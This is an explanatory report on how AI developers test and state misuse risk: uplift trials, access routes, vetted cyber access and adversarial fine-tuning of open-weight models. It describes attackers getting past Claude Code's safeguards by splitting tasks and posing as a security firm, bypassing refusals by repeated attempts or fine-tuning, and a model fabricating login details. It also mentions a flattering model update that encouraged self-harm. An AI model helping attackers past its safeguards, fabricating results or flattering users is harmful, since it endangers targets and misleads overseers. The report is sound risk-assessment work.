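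Developers' policies often use a fixed year instead. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic with those available in 2023. Only the 2023 baseline can include a capable chatbot, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023. Anthropic's control groups had no chatbot, which probably makes uplift look larger than it would against Anthropic's stated baseline. Useful material added to the internet since 2023 may offset some of this effect.

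Uplift measured against a fixed-year baseline includes the small gains from successive releases, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. If last year's model already exceeded the 2021 baseline by a wide margin, this year's will too, and withholding it may change little.

For that decision, existing models are the better baseline, and NIST includes them when it asks about marginal risk. The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Opus 4's users scored 38 points more than the internet-only group but only 21 points more than Sonnet 4's users, which is 1.5 times as high instead of 2.53 times. (Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one, so the true gap may be smaller.) A writer who uses existing models as the baseline also has to say which ones. A rival's model with strong safeguards is a different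 baseline from a downloadable model whose safeguards anyone can remove, and none of the six control groups had either.

One trial can measure uplift against two baselines if the researchers add a third group. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, one group of biologists had only the internet, one had Opus 4.6 and one had the new model. The extra group required ten more participants, and it let readers see the new model's uplift over both the internet alone and Opus 4.6.

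More recently, Anthropic has published human tests with no baseline group. For its September 2026 model report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using AI and asked for a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the teams had specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This is decent evidence that people with the model can make up for missing expertise, but it does not measure uplift, because every team had the model. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way.

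In the same report, experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model rated its uplift from 0 to 4. The median rating among biologists was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of three chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Such ratings are useful for finding weaknesses, but each depends on the expert's judgement of what they could have done without the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons depends mostly on exercises like this one.

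### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone who says a particular model raises biological risk needs both a sound account of how it would do so and a sound test of that account. The paper finds the available studies too weak on both counts and concludes that the evidence does not support the popular concerns about AI and biology.

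That was a fair description of the published trials in December 2024. RAND and OpenAI had both reported null results, and neither had tested anyone in a laboratory. But a lack of evidence for a concern doesn't refute it, as the invented trial above shows, and the paper's conclusion explicitly covered only the studies and models of its time. In later trials, Opus 4's users wrote much better plans than the control group, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study more than tripled their accuracy. These results make it hard to maintain that models add nothing to what a novice can find online. The sceptics still have a good case on laboratory work, because the best trial available found at most a modest benefit.

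The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to prove what. Peppin and colleagues want evidence that a model amplifies risk before accepting that it does. Zhang and colleagues want developers to show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or else to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic took a similar approach with Opus 4, adding protections because it could not rule the danger out. Demanding proof of harm makes sense when the claim is "this model increases risk", but much less sense when the claim is "no meaningful uplift", because that is also a factual claim and needs a trial large enough to have found uplift if there was any.

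### State groups and incident reports

All six trials used stand-ins for private attackers. A trial with a convincing stand-in for a state programme would need dozens of specialists and perhaps years of work, and a government that ran one would be unlikely to publish it. For cyberattacks, researchers have instead asked experts to estimate the uplift. Developers also publish reports of misuse they have caught on their own services.

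In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models for tasks such as researching targets, translating documents and fixing code, and OpenAI judged that they had gained little beyond what ordinary tools offered. In January 2025 Google described similar uses of Gemini by state-backed groups and judged that the groups were working faster but had not gained new abilities.

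Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. A group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The attackers got past the safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and posing as a security firm testing defences. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. It also found that the model's output sometimes overstated results or included made-up login details, so the attackers had to check it.

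Such a report can establish that a certain kind of attacker exists, which product it used, and that the safeguards failed at least once. A developer can then no longer say that state groups have no interest in a public chatbot or could not get one to help. But an incident has no control group, so the model's share of the work does not measure its uplift. The group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff and no AI. If it would have needed ten people without AI and now needs two, the gain is in scale, and its size depends on how many more attacks the other eight can carry out, which an outsider cannot work out from a single campaign.

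The number of incidents is also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. The company usually makes the attribution to a state, and it may have to withhold some of the evidence. The three reports concern hacking and influence operations, so they don't show how much a model would help a state's biological weapons programme. A state group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers will not appear in a developer's logs.

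## Stating how the attacker reaches the model: chat, API, fine-tuning or weights

The access route affects what appears in the developer's logs, how the attacker can change the model, which safeguards remain and how far the developer can withdraw the model. The table orders six routes roughly by how much they let an attacker do.

| Access route | What the attacker can change | What the developer can see | Safeguards left | Can the developer withdraw access? |
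|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | The wording of requests, and any uploaded files | Conversations, tied to an account | All those in the app | Yes |
| Developer API | Also the standing instructions, the tools and the volume of requests | Requests and answers, but not what the customer's software does with them | Trained refusals, and any filters the developer runs on the API | Yes |
| Vetted access | Much the same as on the API | The same, plus more about who the customer is | Monitoring and a reduced set of refusals | Yes |
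| Fine-tuning through an API | Also the model's behaviour, by supplying training examples | The training examples, requests and answers | Filters and monitoring, but trained refusals may weaken | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Everything | Nothing, if the attacker runs the model privately | Gaps in what the model learned, and refusals until someone trains them away | No |
| Stolen weights | Everything | Nothing, perhaps not even the theft | The same as for downloadable weights | No |

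### Chat windows and developer APIs

In a consumer app, the developer chooses the tools and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An API customer can write those instructions, attach other tools and have a program send requests continuously.

An attacker can get past a safeguard just by making enough attempts. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of attempts at a harmful request, the attempts are independent, and nobody closes the account. Someone who types ten attempts has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through, while a program that sends 500 has a chance of over 99%. Testers who typed only a few requests into a chat window would badly underestimate the program's chances. Monitoring should catch the program, so a claim about an API also depends on how quickly the developer notices the customer running it.

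The developer may also see less of how its model is used through an API. When a company builds an app on someone else's model, the model's developer may not be able to identify the app's users. Some business customers also have "zero data retention", meaning the developer does not keep their requests and answers. Botcrawl, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI might limit its more permissive cyber models in such cases and on other companies' platforms, because it knows less there about who is asking and why.

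A chatbot's web and developer interfaces can differ even without an attack. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that ran the test, found that 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

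Both statements could be true. The developer interface may have lacked a safeguard that makes little difference on the web. To find out, the testers would need to ask the same questions on both surfaces at about the same time and publish an error rate for each. Web search is one feature that could plausibly explain a difference. In its 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic says that Claude can find recent information when search is enabled, and that it used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether election questions trigger a search. A developer who calls the API without adding a search tool gets answers from the model based on its training.

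Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies blamed an earlier round of poor results on the use of APIs. Anthropic had also told the outlet that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

An attacker can choose how to reach the model, so a weakness in the API counts in full even if the consumer app is sound. This makes "you tested the wrong surface" a poor objection to a misuse test. The objection is reasonable when the people at risk are voters, most of whom will never use an API.

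### Vetted access in 2026

A defender who tests a company's servers needs much the same help as a criminal who wants to break into them. A model that refuses both is of little use for defence. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer models with looser safeguards to people and organisations they have vetted.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three access levels: the default GPT-5.5, the same model with "trusted access" for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. It illustrates them with a published flaw in a web software package. If a user asks for a working demonstration of the attack, the default model refuses or offers a harmless alternative, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model writes the demonstration. If the user then asks to try the attack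 on a live website, the trusted-access version declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tries it on a local test server.

OpenAI wrote that this first GPT-5.5-Cyber was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT‑5.5". That may well be right, but uplift also depends on safeguards, which differ between the access levels. OpenAI's case for accepting the extra risk depends on its vetting and monitoring, and the announcement gives no failure rate for either.

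By late November, OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. An approved customer's safeguards depend on both the tier and the model:

| Model | Not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, except in workspaces approved for Red | Reduced refusals |
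| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. Red is for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. Approval only takes effect on requests for which the customer switches Daybreak on. A Red customer can get reduced refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra through OpenAI's Responses API, but always gets standard safeguards through the Chat Completions API. "GPT-6.1 Terra on the API" is therefore too vague for a misuse-risk claim, because it doesn't specify which safeguards apply.

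In April, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a much smaller group, which included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, under the name Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the company limited access because the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of Anthropic's model report, describes filters that monitor the partners' exchanges for misuse but do not block them. Anthropic was claiming that the model offered large uplift and that few people could get it.

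In June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. The company reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this figure does not measure how often attackers get past them. A finding about Fable 5's risk also cannot be applied to Mythos 5 without reassessing the safeguards and the users.

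How well vetting works depends on the attacker. A lone novice will struggle to pass as a security professional, while an intelligence service can set up a real security company. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 only had to present itself to the model as a security firm, whereas a Daybreak applicant has to convince OpenAI's reviewers.

An attacker can also steal an approved account, which is presumably why OpenAI asks individuals for a physical key. The checks can fail too: OpenAI acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were affected. A developer can withdraw hosted access after such a mistake, but it can't undo what a user has already done with the answers.

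### Fine-tuning through an API

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads training examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer then calls the altered model through the API. Businesses use this to teach a model their house style or trade vocabulary, but an attacker can use it to weaken the model's refusals.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites several papers that demonstrated such attacks through fine-tuning APIs. It also cites evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour, so a customer with no bad intentions may unknowingly end up with a less guarded model.

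A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service keeps defences that it would lose by releasing the weights. It can screen the training examples, keep its filters running, test the altered model before anyone uses it and delete it. Screening can miss examples that look harmless individually but together change the model's behaviour. Safety tests of the original model are weak evidence about altered versions, so the developer should test some of those too. A developer that doesn't offer fine-tuning for the model in question can briefly say so.

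### Downloaded and stolen weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

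Anyone with the weights can run the model without its filters, and trained refusals take only a little longer to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the job laborious. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful abilities to see how far an attacker might get. A novice doesn't need to do this fine-tuning, because other people have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained away.

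The most durable protection is probably to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. In some experiments, this has greatly reduced what models know about biological threats. Casper and colleagues report mixed results overall, and they doubt whether filtering can separate abilities as closely related as attacking and defending a computer network.

Many attackers won't need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking a few more times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of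 a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI's experience with earlier open models is consistent with their result for Z.ai's model.

An attacker who uses open weights can sometimes still be detected. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a hosting company to run them, and the company can keep records and close accounts. Anyone who can afford to rent or buy the hardware can avoid this oversight. For reasons like these, Anterola and colleagues treat open weights as more exposed to misuse than a public API.

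An open-weight developer can plan for misuse because it knows it has published the model. A developer whose weights are stolen gets no such warning, and the thief has the same control over the model as someone who downloads open weights. The thief may also get a better model than anyone can download, such as an unreleased model or a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusals and which developers keep for testing. A verdict based on tests of the public product does not cover this case. Developers usually treat theft as a separate security question, which is reasonable as long as the claim states the assumption that the weights will not be stolen.

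### How long closed access lasts

The ways an attacker can reach a model can change. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had assessed it as an open-weight model, so a claim about its access that was true in mid-August was out of date about a month later.

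More often, a closed model stays closed and someone else releases weights that are about as good. Researchers estimate the delay by finding closed models that scored the same as today's best open model and measuring the time between their releases.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
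| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | An index of general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | An index of general ability | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |

The second row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The last two come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the first two rows aren't good evidence that the cyber gap is widening. AISI's own figures show it narrowing from a range of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

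The gap in general ability looks shorter than the cyber gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that it averaged four months in the first part of 2026. A developer making a cyber claim should therefore use a cyber estimate, though that is also an average over many skills.

Raschka's 93 days runs from 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, to 3 December. But the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1's score, came out on 4 November, after only 64 days. The lag on the day of the open release is more useful for predicting how long a closed model will stay ahead. For the models Raschka lists, it ranges from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo. If Anthropic had argued on 1 September that attackers could get Fable 5.1's general abilities only through its own guarded services, the argument would have held for about nine weeks.

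The count starts when a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so his figures may understate how far open models are behind the laboratories' best internal work. AISI's result may instead overstate the gap, because its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would.

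Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, is a good test of how long restricting access works. Fasano and colleagues wrote in late September, by their count five months after the announcement, that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". Epoch AI's estimate roughly agrees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, which means late March to late April.

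Some commentators concluded prematurely that restriction was pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be kept from malicious people. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2, the leading open model that month, significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. The restriction also gave Glasswing's partners time to look for vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 in critical software before similar models were widely available.

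The value of such a head start depends on how fast defenders can use it. Finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches them, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A six-month lead helps a browser maker much more than it helps a hospital that needs a year to update its computers.

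A developer that relies on closed access should therefore put a date on its claim and commit to reviewing it when an open-weight model reaches the same level on the relevant tests. For cyber claims, the estimates above suggest planning a review within about six months. They don't indicate when to review biology claims, and AISI warns against extending its cyber result to other abilities.

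## Testing open-weight models after adversarial fine-tuning

Third parties publish versions of open-weight models with the refusals trained away, so a refusal rate measured on the original model applies to the version a serious attacker has least reason to use.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier reports on open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Their results show that this method can be badly misleading. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, but after OpenAI's researchers retrained it, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

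A refusal rate can be misleading even for the released version. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software, so an attacker may only have to leave out the motive. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting.

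Refusals still offer some protection against a person who uses the released version through a hosting company and makes little effort to get around them. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models than in smaller ones. If that holds, refusal rates will become more misleading as open models grow.

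### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

For their test of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning and can spend millions of dollars on computing. The attacker also has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) and can collect training material on harmful subjects, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit makes sense because an attacker who could do that would not need OpenAI's weights.

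OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, however, concerns help for novices, and no novice fits this description. The test makes sense if a skilled team modifies the model and a novice downloads the result. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have, so they treat the results as helping to estimate an upper bound on novice uplift. A claim based on such a test should describe both who modifies the model and who uses it.

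They tried two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. The second also trained the model in a particular field. In biology, the model was trained on specialist questions with access to a web browser. In cybersecurity, it was trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

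The comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all open-weight and tested as their developers released them, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. The cybersecurity tests used the ordinary version, because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

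The helpful-only version of o3 is a generous baseline because attackers could not use it directly. If they could get past o3's safeguards only some of the time, the comparison understates how much gpt-oss offered them.

| Test | What the model had to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | About the same as all three |
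| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose failures in 52 protocols that are not online | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio | Answer questions on pathogens, molecular biology and virology | About the same on average | Roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
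| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Break into flawed programs | Worse | Not compared |
| Cyber ranges | Attack five small simulated networks | Both solved none without hints | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, despite extra training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the model underperforms o3. That is a fair summary of OpenAI's own tests, but the two models performed about equally on SecureBio's.

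Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. Neither improved hacking much. There were no refusals to remove in the cyber tests, because the original gpt-oss never refused. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. To keep the test fair, the researchers had blocked websites that published solutions. Browsing could be more useful to a real attacker exploiting a known flaw, who may find a published explanation of it.

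The model mostly failed at hacking because it was a poor agent. It misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Training it on a few hundred more hacking puzzles did little to fix these habits, and scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far an attacker could get by making the model try again and again. They fitted this formula to its scores on the professional challenges:

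share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 20% chance on each would need only seven to have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. If α is lower, a model that has failed once tends to fail again for the same reason. On the fitted curve, reaching 75% took 367 attempts. A well-resourced attacker could make that many while searching open-source code on private machines, but hundreds of failures on a live network could expose the attacker.

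### How much weight the result can bear

The study's weaknesses bias its results in different directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it was, so the conclusion that its release added little is cautious in this respect.

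Other weaknesses in the tests could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, was simple, and earlier research had found that more elaborate scaffolds improve hacking performance. The researchers also did not add back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a determined attacker might try this.

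Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps where attackers are likely to get stuck. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later showed that a good score on written questions may be a poor guide to how a novice performs at the bench. Some test scores had margins of error several percentage points wide, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

The term "worst case" slightly overstates what the test can show. A tampering test can only establish that an attacker could get at least this far, although Tse and colleagues describe such tests as a way to get tighter upper bounds on what attackers could extract from a model. A state with a larger budget might get further, as might an ordinary criminal in 2028 with better training methods, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights in the meantime. The test was still demanding for its time, because few attackers had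 training software as good as OpenAI's. A claim based on it should include the test's date, budget and methods, and the developer can repeat the test as methods improve.

The claim should also specify the model version. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, cites the study as finding gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on tacit knowledge, but doesn't specify the version of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned version scored one point higher than o3. The gap is small, but a reader who knows only the first figure would wrongly think the closed model scored higher than the fine-tuned one.

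### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer can assess both the marginal and the absolute risk of releasing a model. Marginal risk is the risk the release adds to that from tools attackers already have. Absolute risk is how dangerous the model is in itself, judged against a fixed threshold. In the gpt-oss study, the comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen is mostly evidence about marginal risk. The comparison with o3 is also evidence about absolute risk, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High threshold.

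Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, arguing that a developer can do little once the weights are out. This is only half convincing, because being unable to withdraw a model is at least as good a reason to worry about its absolute risk.

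The case for looking at marginal risk is strong when an equally capable model is already free to download. Withholding a second one would barely inconvenience an attacker and would deprive researchers and defenders of a useful tool. But a rule based only on marginal risk doesn't limit how far the total risk can rise over successive releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, the danger threshold is 60, and every developer will release a model if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one available. After seven releases, the best open model could score 61 without any developer having broken the rule.

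Wallace and colleagues warn about this possibility and urge open-weight developers to consider absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so part of the baseline was out of date before OpenAI published its study. Biology exams and hacking tests also miss some added risks. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

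The choice between open and closed models as the baseline matters even more. Tse and colleagues would set the amount of testing by comparing a new open model with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, and one well below them a lighter check. If closed models improve quickly, a dangerous open model could fall well below them and get only the lighter check. Open-weight models now roughly match the hacking ability for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and a model with that ability and no safeguards does not become safe just because the best closed models have improved further.

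A fixed threshold would avoid this problem. Elsewhere in the framework, Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them. That seems to be the better principle.

### Which releases of 2026 include such a test

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their method. Some may have done so without publishing the results, but a comparable published test is hard to find for the 2026 open-weight models from Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Google or Amazon. OpenAI's own published test dates from 2025.

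In a framework written with Concordia AI, Z.ai calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for an open-weight release. The framework states that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after completing its safety evaluations, but it does not specify whether any of those evaluations used a fine-tuned version. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on cyber capability or safeguards for the earlier GLM-5.2.

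Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December with scores for coding, science and office work, and promoted the option to customise it with one's own data. The scores help customers choose a model, but they cannot support a claim about misuse, especially by someone who uses that option to adapt Ergo for an attack.

Government evaluators have done some of the missing testing, mainly on models as released. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

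The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in browser software. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, which the most capable models did in about half the cases. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The assessment does not describe a version fine-tuned for attacks.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was broader, but less of it concerned misuse. Digital Today reported that the evaluation used nine tests in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These tests are useful for measuring how far DeepSeek is behind its American rivals, but they don't measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon once its refusals were removed.

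CAISI states that it tested no version of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed. How much this matters probably depends on the field. As released, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 showed little resistance to exploit work, so removing their refusals might add little for a hacker. Additional hacking training also improved gpt-oss little, but this is weaker evidence about current models, since gpt-oss failed largely because it performed poorly as an agent. A more competent agent might gain more from specialist training.

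The omission is more serious in biology, where removing refusals made a large difference to gpt-oss. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them than the American models did. But the graders measured whether it complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. The results therefore don't show how useful GLM-5.2 would be to a biological attacker, with or without its refusals.

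### Data filtering and tamper resistance as conditions of a claim

Data filtering is a reasonable condition to cite in a claim, but its effect depends on how the developer filtered the data. OpenAI removed some hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little.

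Other attempts at filtering have worked better. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that filtering out material on a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. They add that model reports often omit how much data the developer filtered, which makes attempts hard to compare. If a developer states only that it filtered the training data, readers can't tell whether the filtering worked.

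The attacker's tools also matter. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted adversarial fine-tuning far better than models that developers patched after training. They also caution that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies through a search tool. Since browsing helped gpt-oss so much in biology, a test of a filtered model without a browser would be weak evidence of what an attacker with one could do.

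The evidence is less encouraging for specialised biology models, which work with genetic sequences rather than text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to use fine-tuning to recover harmful abilities that filtering the training data was meant to remove. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers could predict how virulent a virus would be from the internal activity of one model, Evo 2. These predictions were about as good as those from a model trained on unfiltered data. A filter that works on a chatbot may therefore not work on a sequence model, and a developer should not cite evidence about one to support claims about the other.

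Tamper resistance is a different protection that uses extra training to make safeguards harder to remove. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods, and that the usual evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Attackers can also edit the weights directly or merge the model with another one.

"Tamper-resistant" is thus as incomplete a claim as "no meaningful uplift" until the developer says which attacks it tried, how much data and computing the testers had, and at what point the safeguards failed. The resources needed for the first successful attack matter most, because once one well-funded team has removed a safeguard and published the result, the safeguard does little to stop hobbyists who couldn't have removed it themselves.

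## Stating tools, agent software and computing budget

On its own, a language model only produces text. To break into a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands it writes. Most scaffolds work in a loop. Given a goal, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model succeeds, stops trying or reaches a limit that the testers set.

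Web search gives a model facts that it never learned or remembers wrongly. Code execution lets it test its own work and fix mistakes. Specialist software, such as the hacking programs that come with Kali Linux (a version of Linux made for security testing), saves it from writing everything itself. How much a tool helps depends on the field. Web browsing, for example, helped gpt-oss much more with biology than with hacking. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, refers to a "tool-augmented model" without listing the tools, so two testers using different tools could reach different verdicts on the same model.

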